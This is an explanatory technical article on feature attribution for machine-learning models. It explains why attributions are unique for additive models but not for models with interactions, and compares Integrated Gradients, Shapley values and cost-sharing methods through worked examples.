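# Why feature attributions are not unique for non-additive models, and how attribution methods differ

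## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a model, meant to measure how much each input contributed to one prediction. Practitioners call the inputs features. They might be the income and debts on a loan application, the pixels of a photograph, or the words of a film review. Attributions belong to explainable AI, the part of machine learning that tries to help people understand how complicated models behave. Somebody first trains a model to predict well, and a separate procedure then computes the attribution from the finished model and one of its predictions.

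One use of feature attributions is to explain financial decisions to customers. A US lender that turns down an application must disclose the principal reasons, according to the official commentary of the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, though the rule doesn't set how many. These reasons are harder to identify in a model with thousands of parameters than in a short formula. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which UK financial firms relied most on feature importance scores and on SHAP, a family of programs that compute attributions called Shapley values. It also repeats a sample explanation from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which says that a customer's premium depended mainly on driving history (40% impact), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). It is unclear whether these are percentages of the whole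 premium or of the gap between this premium and an average one, and they add up to only 90%.

Model builders also use attributions for their own purposes. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes using SHAP to cut the number of features in a credit model by 88.5%, to 10. The original model was built on data from the online lender Lending Club, and the smaller models performed about as well.

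### A model, an applicant and a baseline

For attribution purposes, a model is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x1, …, xn) and returns one number, f(x). Many real models return more than one number. An image classifier, for example, returns a score for each possible label, so the user must first choose which label's score to attribute. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small neural network to forecast the three variables of a toy weather system and had to compute a separate attribution for each.

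Take an invented loan-scoring model with three features, where income and debt are in thousands of dollars:

score = 500 + 4·income − 5·debt − 30·missed payments

An applicant who earns 60, owes 20 and has missed three payments scores 550. This applicant is the explained input x, the input whose prediction we want to explain.

A feature's contribution to the score of 550 is always relative to something. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame an outcome on a cause tacitly compare it with a situation where the cause is absent. Their definition makes the comparison explicit. An attribution of the prediction at x, relative to a baseline x', is a list (φ1, …, φn) in which φi is the contribution of feature i. The baseline is a reference input; for image models they use an all-black picture. For the loan model, we can use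 a typical successful applicant who earns 45, owes 10, has missed no payments and scores 630. The attribution then has to explain why the score of 550 is 80 points lower.

| Feature | Baseline | Applicant | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 60 | +60 |
| Debt | 10 | 20 | −50 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 3 | −90 |
| Score | 630 | 550 | −80 |

Another baseline would give other numbers. Against an applicant with four missed payments, the same three missed payments would count for +30.

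The numbers in the table describe only the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes attribution from causal effect, the change that would result from intervening on a feature. For example, an applicant who paid off the debt by taking a second job would also change their income, so the −50 beside debt does not predict how paying it off would change the score.

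### Additive models and interactions

The table was easy to fill in because the loan model is additive. Its output is a constant plus a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, f(x) = c + f1(x1) + … + fn(xn). These functions can be nonlinear, so the model would still be additive if the score rose steeply with income up to 50 and hardly at all after that. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list generalised additive models, the statistical version of this form, among the models a person can interpret directly.

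Suppose the bank now decides that missed payments are worse when the applicant owes a lot, and subtracts a further 2·debt·missed payments from the score. The baseline still scores 630, but the applicant drops to 430. Raising debt alone from its baseline value to 20 lowers the score by 50, and adding the three missed payments alone lowers it by 150. Making only these two changes together lowers it by 260, which is 60 more than the sum of the separate falls. Those 60 points are an interaction, the part of an output change that appears only when two or more features change together. The formula doesn't specify how to divide them between debt and missed payments, and there are many defensible ways to do so.

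### Four properties people ask for

Researchers can't check an attribution for a complicated model against a known true one, so they usually argue about which properties an acceptable attribution should have. Four properties come up often.

Completeness requires the contributions to add up to the change in output since the baseline:

φ1 + … + φn = f(x) − f(x')

Game theorists call this requirement efficiency. They met the same problem when dividing the costs of a shared service among its users. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) treats efficiency as part of the attribution question itself, since the aim is to apportion the whole difference. Efficiency matters most when people use the model's output as a quantity. For example, if a model sets an insurance premium and the contributions add up to $30 less than the difference, the customer gets no explanation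 for that $30.

Linearity requires the attribution of a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. For two models f and g and any weights α and β,

φi(αf + βg) = α·φi(f) + β·φi(g)

If a bank averages the scores of two models, it would expect the attributions for the combined score to be the average of the two models' attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi describe attribution as "a kind of forced linearization" of the model, and conclude that it should at least keep any linear structure the model already has.

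Linearity can conflict with completeness in some settings, however. Chen (2025), in *Explaining Risks*, considers dividing a portfolio's risk among its assets, with risk measured by the standard deviation of the return, roughly the size of its typical swing. If a portfolio holds only one asset, all its risk belongs to that asset. Linearity would then make the risk of a portfolio with two assets the sum of their separate risks. But unless the assets move in perfect step, their swings partly cancel, so the actual risk is smaller and completeness fails. This conflict comes from the standard deviation and does not arise when the quantity being divided is the model's prediction.

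The dummy property gives zero to a feature that the model never uses:

if f does not depend on xi, then φi = 0

The dummy property requires that a feature the model never uses get zero attribution. This matters most obviously in fairness audits. If the law forbids a lender to use a feature and the model ignores it, a non-zero attribution would make it look as if the lender had broken the law. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes a feature that doesn't affect the model's output for any input from one that doesn't affect it in some neighbourhood of the explained input. The dummy property covers only the first kind.

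Symmetry requires equal treatment of features that play the same role. If swapping xi and xj never changes f, and the two features have equal values in the explained input and equal values in the baseline, then

φi = φj

If a model uses only the sum of a couple's two salaries, and the partners have equal salaries and equal baselines, there is no reason to credit one salary more than the other.

The word "sensitivity" has several meanings in the literature. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) uses it for the dummy property. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) still lists linearity and dummy among the standard requirements, but uses "sensitivity" for a different requirement, that a feature must get a non-zero number if changing it alone changes the prediction. Elsewhere the word often just means a slope.

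For an additive model, these requirements determine a unique attribution. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove the basic step, where a function depends on a single feature. The dummy property gives every other feature zero, so completeness assigns the whole change in output to that one feature. By linearity, the same argument applies to each term of an additive model, so feature i must receive fi(xi) − fi(x'i). This derivation, which does not use symmetry, gives the numbers in the loan table.

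The same two authors nevertheless think the requirements are too strong, and would keep only linearity. They argue that completeness, linearity and the dummy property, together with some smoothness assumptions, make every method's attribution equal to the feature's slope times its change from the baseline, plus a remainder. If all the methods are close to slope times change, they may share the known faults of that formula. The argument is strongest for nearly linear models. Their limit on the remainder grows with the model's curvature, so it allows very different attributions for a model with strong interactions.

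### What a gradient is

A feature's slope measures how the output responds when that feature changes by a small amount from its value in the explained input and the other features stay fixed. It is the change in output divided by the change in the feature. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one per feature.

The nudge has to be small because a function's slope can change from point to point. Take f(x) = x² at x = 1. A nudge of 0.1 raises the output by 0.21, a ratio of 2.1. A nudge of 0.01 gives a ratio of 2.01, and as the nudge shrinks further, the ratio approaches the gradient, 2. In the loan model with the interaction, another thousand dollars of debt lowers this applicant's score by 5 + 2·3 = 11 points, because the applicant has missed three payments. At the baseline, with none missed, it lowers the score by 5. So an interaction makes the slope of one feature depend on the value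 of another. Software for neural networks computes gradients efficiently. Long before that, weather forecasters used the same quantity, which they called adjoint sensitivity, to trace how a forecast depends on its starting conditions.

### Two requests that both ask for "importance"

Someone who asks which features were important may want to divide the change in output from a baseline among the features, or to know how the output responds when the features move slightly from their current values. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example without interactions in which the correct answers to these two questions rank the features in opposite orders. A person puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another, and a model predicts the capital after ten years as 1.05 times the first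 amount plus 10 times the second. The large investment produces most of the predicted $115,000, with $105,000 against $10,000. (The paper misprints the smaller figure as $1,000, but its total is right.) But the next dollar should go into the small investment, because its slope is nearly ten times as large.

The answers also come in different units. A contribution is in units of the output, so contributions can add up to a total in those units. A slope is in units of output per unit of input. In the additive loan model, the slope for debt is −5 points per thousand dollars. If debt is measured in single dollars, the slope becomes −0.005 points per dollar, but the contribution of debt stays at −50 points.

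A complete method divides the model's output among the features, so its attributions satisfy completeness. The main examples are Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. A local method describes how the model behaves near the explained input, and its attributions need not satisfy completeness. Examples include the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. Ancona and colleagues call these two kinds "global" and "local" attribution, which can be confusing because financial supervisors and many others use "global" for explanations of a model's behaviour over all inputs.

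In general, one list of attributions cannot both divide a change in output among the features and describe how the model behaves near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the gradient fails as a division. A function of one feature rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an explained input of 2, the feature is responsible for the whole increase of 1. The gradient at 2 is zero, which correctly describes the function near 2 but attributes none of the increase to the feature. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows more generally that no list with one number per feature can satisfy both completeness and even a weak version of the local requirement, because a linear model with n features has n slopes and a constant, one number more than the list can hold. *On the (In)fidelity and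 Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) accordingly advises comparing methods of the two kinds separately.

Higgs and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer on a toy weather system, the Lorenz-63 equations, which are a standard example of chaos. Across 500 states, they correlated the gradient with attributions that roughly multiply the gradient by the input, a simple way to estimate contributions relative to an all-zero baseline. The correlation was close to zero, between −0.08 and 0.02. This is partly because two of the three variables are negative about as often as positive, so multiplying by the input often flips the gradient's sign. Even with signs removed, the correlation was at most 0.35, so a forecaster who mistook one kind of answer for the other would often be wrong.

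People who commission explanations sometimes want to know both what drove a decision and how readily it would shift if the inputs changed. According to a description last updated in August 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub is working with the Hong Kong and UK regulators on *Project Noor*, a prototype to help supervisors examine the AI models that banks use. The prototype is meant to show supervisors both things, so it will need two sets of numbers.

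## Why a non-additive model has no unique attribution

### The proof for additive models

An attribution for a model with n features consists of n unknown numbers, and completeness supplies one equation. This leaves n − 1 numbers free, even for an additive model. In the additive loan model, the contributions of income, debt and missed payments must add up to −80. The +60, −50 and −90 in the table satisfy this, but so do −80, 0 and 0, or +1,000, −1,080 and 0. The dummy property doesn't narrow the choice here, because the model uses all three features.

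Linearity lets us apply the dummy property to each one-feature term of the model separately. The whole change in a term then goes to its one feature, so feature i must get fi(xi) − fi(x'i), as in the loan table. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove uniqueness this way in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. The terms themselves are not quite unique, since we could add 7 to f1 and subtract 7 from f2 without changing the model, but such constants cancel in the subtraction and leave the attribution unchanged. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that attributions have a canonical definition for linear models. The proof above extends this to any additive model, even if its terms are nonlinear, for a fixed baseline.

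### Where the proof breaks

Take as a running example the function f(x1, x2) = x1·x2², with explained input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Its values at the four combinations of old and new inputs are:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

For f(x1, x2) = x1·x2², changing either feature alone from 0 to 1, with the other at 0, leaves the output unchanged, while changing both raises it by 1. The proof fails at its first step because x1·x2² can't be written as a function of x1 plus a function of x2. For any such sum, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) is zero, but here it is 1. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses this check on the four corner points to decide whether two features interact.

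The function doesn't split into one-feature terms, so the dummy property doesn't apply. The only remaining constraint is completeness, which requires φ1 + φ2 = 1. Every pair (λ, 1 − λ) satisfies it.

Sensible general methods can produce these pairs. One method changes x1 first and then x2, and credits each feature with the change in output at its own step. The first step leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so the attribution is (0, 1). A second method changes x2 first and gives (1, 0). Both methods satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy property for every function of two features. So does any weighted average of them, and putting weight λ on the second method gives (λ, 1 − λ).

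Even λ = 5 passes, giving the odd result (5, −4). Sun and Sundararajan exclude such cases by also requiring conditional nonnegativity, which means that if a feature has increased, and increasing it never lowers the output, its contribution can't be negative. This limits λ to between 0 and 1, which still leaves infinitely many attributions.

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, trace the problem back to Hastie and Tibshirani, who pointed out in 1986 that a non-additive function has no unique additive explanation. They also cite a simulation by Orlenko and Moore in which some genes affected the outcome independently and others through interactions. Several importance measures, including SHAP, found the genes with the largest independent effects but disagreed about the genes that interacted, as we would expect from the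 proof.

The choice can matter a good deal when money depends on it. In an example from Sun and Sundararajan, a firm buys a good abroad, and its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The manufacturing department controls the amount and the procurement department negotiates the price, and the firm might use the attribution to set their bonuses. Here is what two orders of change give:

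| Order of the changes | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, price, exchange rate | 1 | 55 | 30 |
| Exchange rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 |

Manufacturing is responsible for either 1 or 18 of the increase, and the facts about the firm are the same in both rows. (Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum, but the attribution would then divide the change in the logarithm of spending, which is a different quantity.)

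### Separating single effects from interactions

It helps to find out how much of a change is really in dispute. For two features, the change in output splits into three parts:

- the effect of x1 alone, f(x1, x'2) − f(x'1, x'2)
- the effect of x2 alone, f(x'1, x2) − f(x'1, x'2)
- the interaction, f(x1, x2) − f(x1, x'2) − f(x'1, x2) + f(x'1, x'2)

In the running example the parts are 0, 0 and 1, so the whole change is interaction and has no unique split between the features. In the loan model with the extra penalty, the parts are −50 for debt, −150 for missed payments and −60 for the interaction. The extra penalty, 2·debt·missed payments, subtracts 120 points for this applicant, but only 60 of them count as interaction. The other 60 belong to missed payments alone, because this applicant's missed payments would incur that much of the penalty even at the baseline debt of 10. The split between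 single effects and interactions therefore depends on the baseline as well as the formula.

If we share the 60 points between the two features, debt gets between −50 and −110 and missed payments get between −150 and −210. Missed payments hurt the applicant more than debt under every such split, so a lender that only needs the main reason for a refusal can ignore the ambiguity here.

With more features, there is one term for each group of them. Let f(x_S) be the output when the features in group S have their explained values and all the others stay at the baseline. The term for S is what remains of the change after subtracting the terms of all smaller groups inside it:

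m(S) = f(x_S) − f(x') − (the sum of m(T) over all smaller non-empty groups T within S)

Game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend when S has at least two members. A model with n features has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. The firm's spending has seven:

| Group | Term |
|---|---|
| Amount | 1 |
| Price | 44 |
| Exchange rate | 2 |
| Amount and price | 11 |
| Amount and exchange rate | 0.5 |
| Price and exchange rate | 22 |
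| All three | 5.5 |
| Total | 86 |

Single features account for 47 of the increase, and the other 39 comes from interactions.

Once the baseline is fixed, only one such table is possible. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, define a pure interaction of a group as a function that depends on exactly the features in the group and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. They prove that every function can be written in only one way as a sum of pure interactions, one per group. The ambiguity arises when we reduce the seven numbers in the table to three attributions, one per feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe the usual requirements as limits on how a method may do this. Linearity requires the method to treat each term separately, the dummy property requires it to divide a term only among the features in its group, and completeness requires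 it to distribute the whole term. None of these requirements determines how a term is divided within its group.

The decomposition is unique once a baseline is fixed. Tan and colleagues say it is not unique because they don't assume a single baseline, and without a baseline or a similar convention, amounts can be moved freely between the single effects and the interactions. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) describes versions that average over a distribution of inputs instead of using one baseline. These are also unique, but only after the user decides whether the averaging should respect the correlations between features.

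Sun and Sundararajan count how much freedom is left. A group of s features has s − 1 free shares, since the last share follows from the others. Over all groups of k features, this comes to

k·2^(k−1) − 2^k + 1

which is 1 for two features, 5 for three and 4,097 for ten. These are choices in the rule. The resulting list is less free, because the firm's three contributions must still add up to 86.

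The count applies to multilinear functions, in which no feature appears to a higher power than one. The firm's spending is multilinear, but x1·x2² isn't. For multilinear functions, Sun and Sundararajan also prove that the only attribution rules satisfying linearity, conditional nonnegativity and a slightly stronger dummy property are weighted averages of the attributions from each possible order of changing the features. Under every such rule, the amount gets between 1 and 18, the price between 44 and 82.5, and the exchange rate between 2 and 30. The price therefore always ranks first, while the amount and the exchange rate can change places.

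*Beyond feature attribution* (2026) warns that additive explanations include interactions in the numbers for single features, so users may think that the model treats each feature independently. A manager who sees only a single list, in which the amount contributed 18, can't tell that only 1 of the 18 came from the amount alone.

### Fourteen methods as allocation rules

Tan and colleagues describe three broad ways to treat an interaction. A method can leave it out, count it in full for every feature involved, or divide it among those features. In the running example, these give attributions of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (λ, 1 − λ). The first two avoid having to choose a division, but the first undercounts the change and the second overcounts it.

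Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, show that many published methods are allocation rules of this kind. They start from a Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of terms. Each term is a number times a product of powers of the features' changes from the baseline. The function x1·x2² is already in this form, with a single term. Terms that involve one feature make up its independent effect, and terms that involve several make up their interaction effect. For any group of two or more features, the interaction terms add up to exactly the m(S) defined above. Deng and colleagues then write the attribution of feature i as

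φi = Σj w(i,j)·(independent effect of feature j) + Σ_S w(i,S)·(interaction effect of group S)

The methods differ in their weights w.

Their example is a model that recognises a study room, with score 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each feature is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. With all three objects present, the score is 5. Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time to its baseline and records how far the output falls, gives 5 to the book and 2 each to the desk and the lamp. These add up to 9 because the method counts the interaction term three times. Shapley values give the book 3⅔ and the others ⅔ each, which adds up to 5.

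Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful allocation. It should cover nearly all of the expansion (low approximation error), give nothing to features that play no part in an effect (no unrelated allocation), and hand out each effect exactly once (complete allocation). The fourteen methods fare as follows:

| Methods | Treatment of interactions | Principles broken |
|---|---|---|
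| Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, Shapley values, Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel | Divide each one among the features involved | None |
| Gradient×Input, Grad-CAM, LRP-ε | Use only first-order terms | Low approximation error |
| Occlusion-1, Prediction Difference | Give each one in full to every feature involved | Complete allocation |
| Occlusion-patch | Gives each one in full to every pixel of any patch it touches | No unrelated allocation, complete allocation |
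| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | Give part of some to features outside the group | No unrelated allocation |

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and Prediction Difference does the same with Occlusion-1. The LRP, Deep Taylor, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP methods pass credit backwards through a neural network, layer by layer. Except for LRP-ε, the results for these layer-by-layer methods describe a single step between layers, so they don't show how each method divides an interaction across a whole network. LIME and SmoothGrad are not among the fourteen methods.

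The scheme fits some methods better than others. Gradient×Input multiplies each feature's slope by its value. In the running example, the slopes at (1, 1) are 1 and 2, so it gives (1, 2). The expansion around the baseline contains no independent effects, so a rule that used only those would give (0, 0). Deng and colleagues fit the method in by expanding around the explained input instead. They also say it satisfies complete allocation, although its attributions sum to 3 and the actual change is 1. Complete allocation is weaker than completeness because it requires only that a method fully distribute the terms it uses.

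The three principles don't determine a unique attribution. The six methods in the first row of the table satisfy all three and can still disagree, because the principles don't restrict the shares within a group. Any λ between 0 and 1 would also satisfy them. Deng and colleagues say that satisfying the principles doesn't make an attribution ideal, and that the best choice depends on the task.

### Whether symmetry settles the split

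The arguments so far have not used symmetry, which determines the attribution in some cases. For f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, with the same input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), swapping the features changes nothing, so each must get an attribution of ½.

But symmetry in this sense applies only under two conditions, and each can fail. First, the function must stay the same when the two features trade places. The running example, x1·x2², is 4 at (1, 2) and 2 at (2, 1), so symmetry places no limit on λ. Second, the two features must have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The function min(x1, x2) meets the first condition but not the second at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). If both features grow in proportion, x1 is the smaller throughout and gets all the credit. If we change one feature at a time and average the two orders, each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues,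 who give this example, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

Sun and Sundararajan add the requirement that an attribution stay the same when a feature is measured in other units or from another zero point, as when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Suppose f is x1·x2, and the input goes from (0, 0) to (2, 5). If we rescale both features to run from 0 to 1, the function becomes 10 times their product. The features are now interchangeable and have equal values, so each gets 5. This requirement, together with those above and one that the features' names must not matter, determines a unique attribution for every multilinear function, and for any sum of a multilinear and an additive function. The firm's 86 then divides into about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate.

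Some non-additive models therefore have a unique attribution, if one accepts enough requirements. The running example does not, because no change of units turns x2² into x2. Sun and Sundararajan prove that outside their class of functions, two methods that meet all the requirements give different attributions. With a single baseline, these methods are Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. A typical neural network is also outside the class.

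A stronger version of symmetry, which Sarpong and Commey list separately from the version above, would determine the attribution in every case. It depends only on the model's outputs when each feature is either on (at its explained value) or off (at its baseline value). In the running example, switching on x1 alone gives 0 and so does switching on x2 alone, so the two count as interchangeable and λ must be ½. The same reasoning applies to any group of features. The group's interaction term appears only when every member is on, so the members are interchangeable in that term and must share it equally. By linearity, adding up these shares gives the whole attribution. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 uniqueness theorem uses this argument.

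The theorem is correct, but its version of symmetry assumes that only the model's outputs with each feature on or off matter. The functions x1·x2, x1·x2² and x1·x2⁵⁰ have the same outputs at all four on/off combinations for this input and baseline, so they must all get the same attribution. Someone who thinks the model's behaviour between those four points should count has no reason to accept that assumption.

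## Dividing an output difference: Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

### Path methods

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both follow the output as the input moves from the baseline to the explained input, but they take different routes. A path method is a complete method that follows a route between these two points and credits each feature with the change it causes on the way. Let γ(t) be the position on the route at time t, with γ(0) = x' and γ(1) = x. Feature i then gets

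φi = ∫₀¹ (slope of f in feature i at γ(t)) · (speed of feature i at time t) dt

The slope times the speed is the rate at which feature i is changing the output at that moment, and the integral adds up these changes from start to finish.

Every path method satisfies completeness, because the small changes along the path add up to the total change in output. It also satisfies the dummy property, because an unused feature's slope is zero everywhere, and linearity, because the slope of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their slopes. These arguments hold for any path, so the three properties don't determine which path to use.

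In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) illustrate attribution for the function x1·x2 by drawing the route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) inside a square, with x1 on the horizontal axis. The contribution of x1 is the area under the route, and the contribution of x2 is the area above it. The two areas add to 1, and bending the route moves area from one feature to the other.

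The same thing happens in the running example, x1·x2². If x2 equals x1 to the power k along the route, x1 gets 1/(2k + 1) and x2 gets the rest. With k = 10, x2 stays near zero for most of the route, and x1 gets 1/21. With k = 0.1, x2 rises well before x1 does, and x1 gets 5/6. Every split (λ, 1 − λ) with λ between 0 and 1 comes from some route.

### Integrated Gradients follows the straight line

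Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2017, uses the straight line from the baseline to the explained input. All features set off together, and at time t each has covered the same fraction t of its own distance. Feature i therefore moves at the constant speed xi − x'i, and the formula becomes

φi = (xi − x'i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x' + t·(x − x')) dt

where ∂f/∂xi is the slope of f in feature i. A feature's contribution is its change from the baseline times its average slope along the line.

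In the running example, the input at time t is (t, t). The slope in x1 is x2², which equals t² on the line, and the slope in x2 is 2·x1·x2, which equals 2t². Their averages over t from 0 to 1 are 1/3 and 2/3. Both features change by 1, so these averages are the attributions.

Averaging the gradient along the line also fixes its failure on the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives the full output change of 1.

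Completeness lets users add up contributions over groups of features. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. In another chemistry network, several atoms got identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the network's design, which made atoms of the same type contribute identically if they had the same number of each kind of bond.

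### Shapley values average over all orders

To compute Shapley values, we switch the features one at a time, each in a single jump from its baseline value to its explained value, and credit each feature with the resulting change in output. We then average each feature's credit over all possible orders. In the running example, averaging the (0, 1) and (1, 0) we found earlier gives (½, ½).

For the firm that buys a good abroad, there are six orders:

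| Order of the changes | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, price, exchange rate | 1 | 55 | 30 |
| Amount, exchange rate, price | 1 | 82.5 | 2.5 |
| Price, amount, exchange rate | 12 | 44 | 30 |
| Price, exchange rate, amount | 18 | 44 | 24 |
| Exchange rate, amount, price | 1.5 | 82.5 | 2 |
| Exchange rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 |
| Average | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same averages here, because spending is multilinear.

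The change at a feature's jump depends only on which features jumped before it, and not on their order. We can therefore group the orders and write

φi = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(x_S∪i) − f(x_S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of features in S. As before, f(x_S) is the output when only the features in S are switched. The weight in the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the features before i are exactly those in S.

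Sundararajan and Najmi call this version baseline Shapley. Other versions don't hold the remaining features at a fixed baseline and can give very different numbers.

The two methods are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Sundararajan and Najmi describe cutting each feature's change into m equal steps and treating every step as a separate feature. If we compute Shapley values for all the steps and add up those that belong to the same feature, the result approaches Integrated Gradients as m grows, provided that the model is smooth. In the running example, x1 gets

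(2m + 1) / (6m)

which is 0.5 for m = 1, 0.417 for m = 2, 0.35 for m = 10 and 0.335 for m = 100. Integrated Gradients is therefore what Shapley values become when features can change a little at a time.

### Three functions on which they differ

When the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers among the features in proportion to their exponents, while Shapley values divide it equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) give the example x1¹⁰⁰·x2, with both features equal to 2. Integrated Gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to x1, and Shapley values attribute half. They consider the equal split naive because the computation multiplies by x1 a hundred times and by x2 only once.

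That argument is weaker when the features can only be 0 or 1, for example when each records whether a word appears in a review. Then x2² always equals x2, so x1·x2² and x1·x2 agree on every possible input. Integrated Gradients still gives (1/3, 2/3) for the first formula and (½, ½) for the second, because it uses slopes at points such as (0.5, 0.5) that no review could produce. Shapley values give (½, ½) for both.

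The two answers we met earlier for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) come from Integrated Gradients, which gives (1, 0), and Shapley values, which give (½, ½). Integrated Gradients gives everything to the smaller feature, which Sundararajan and Najmi find reasonable because that feature is the critical one. However, its attribution can change abruptly when a different feature becomes the smaller one. Moving the input from (1, 1.01) to (1, 0.99) changes the attribution from (1, 0) to (0, 0.99), while the Shapley values change only from 0.5 each to 0.495 each. At exactly (1, 1), Integrated Gradients is undefined, because the whole line runs along the crease where min has no slope. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, warn that Integrated Gradients can be hypersensitive to the input in networks with such creases, which include most image classifiers.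 They also prove a limit on how fast the attribution can change for a model whose slopes change gradually.

(Readers who look up Sundararajan and Najmi's own min example, at the input (5, 1), will find Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. These are a mistake. Their definition gives ½ each there too.)

Their other example is (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 216. The slopes with respect to x1 and x2 are equal at every point, so Integrated Gradients divides the 216 in the ratio 5:1, giving 180 to x1 and 36 to x2. Shapley values average over the two orders of switching the inputs from their baseline values. Switching x1 first adds 125, and x2 then adds 91. Switching x2 first adds 1, and x1 then adds 215. The averages are 170 for x1 and 46 for x2.

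| Function and explained input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x1·x2² at (1, 1) | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) | 180, 36 | 170, 46 |

For the cubed sum, the methods rank the features the same way and give them attributions of roughly similar size. In the other two rows, one method attributes clearly more to one feature, while the other gives the features equal attributions.

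### Cost sharing in economics

Economists faced the same choice long before machine learning researchers did. In a cost-sharing problem, several customers order different quantities from a shared facility, and a cost function gives the total bill, which must be divided among them. The cost function corresponds to the model, the orders to the feature values, and an order of zero to the baseline. Integrated Gradients corresponds to a method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Baseline Shapley corresponds to the Shapley–Shubik method, named after Shapley and Martin Shubik.

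Moulin and Shenker (1992) later proposed a third method in *Serial Cost Sharing*. The customer with the smallest order pays an equal share of what the facility would cost if everyone ordered that amount. The remaining customers then equally divide the added cost of raising their orders to the second-smallest, and so on. A customer with a small order therefore never pays for the extra cost that large orders cause.

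Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, connects all three methods to ways of rationing a single good. Suppose the facility fills the orders gradually. It could always have filled the same fraction of every order, which is the straight line of Aumann and Shapley. It could line the customers up at random and fill each order completely before starting the next, which gives the Shapley–Shubik method. Or it could hand everyone equal amounts until the smallest order is full, and then carry on with the others, which gives serial cost sharing. If the cost is the cube of the total quantity and the orders are 5 and 1, the bills are:

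| How the facility fills the orders | Cost-sharing method | Bill for 5 units | Bill for 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fraction of each | Aumann–Shapley | 180 | 36 |
| One after another, in random order | Shapley–Shubik | 170 | 46 |
| Equal amounts until one is full | Serial | 212 | 4 |

Serial cost sharing works well when everyone orders the same good. It fits most models poorly, because what counts as "equal amounts" of income and missed payments would depend on whether we measure income in dollars or thousands of dollars.

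### The property that selects each method

Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, considered only methods that satisfy the dummy property and additivity, and worked out which pairs of extra requirements lead to which method. Additivity is a weaker form of linearity in which the shares for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the shares for each function.

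Two of their requirements matter most for attribution. Under the one Sundararajan and Najmi call proportionality, attributions must be proportional to the feature values if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Under demand monotonicity, if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising that feature in the explained input must not lower its attribution.

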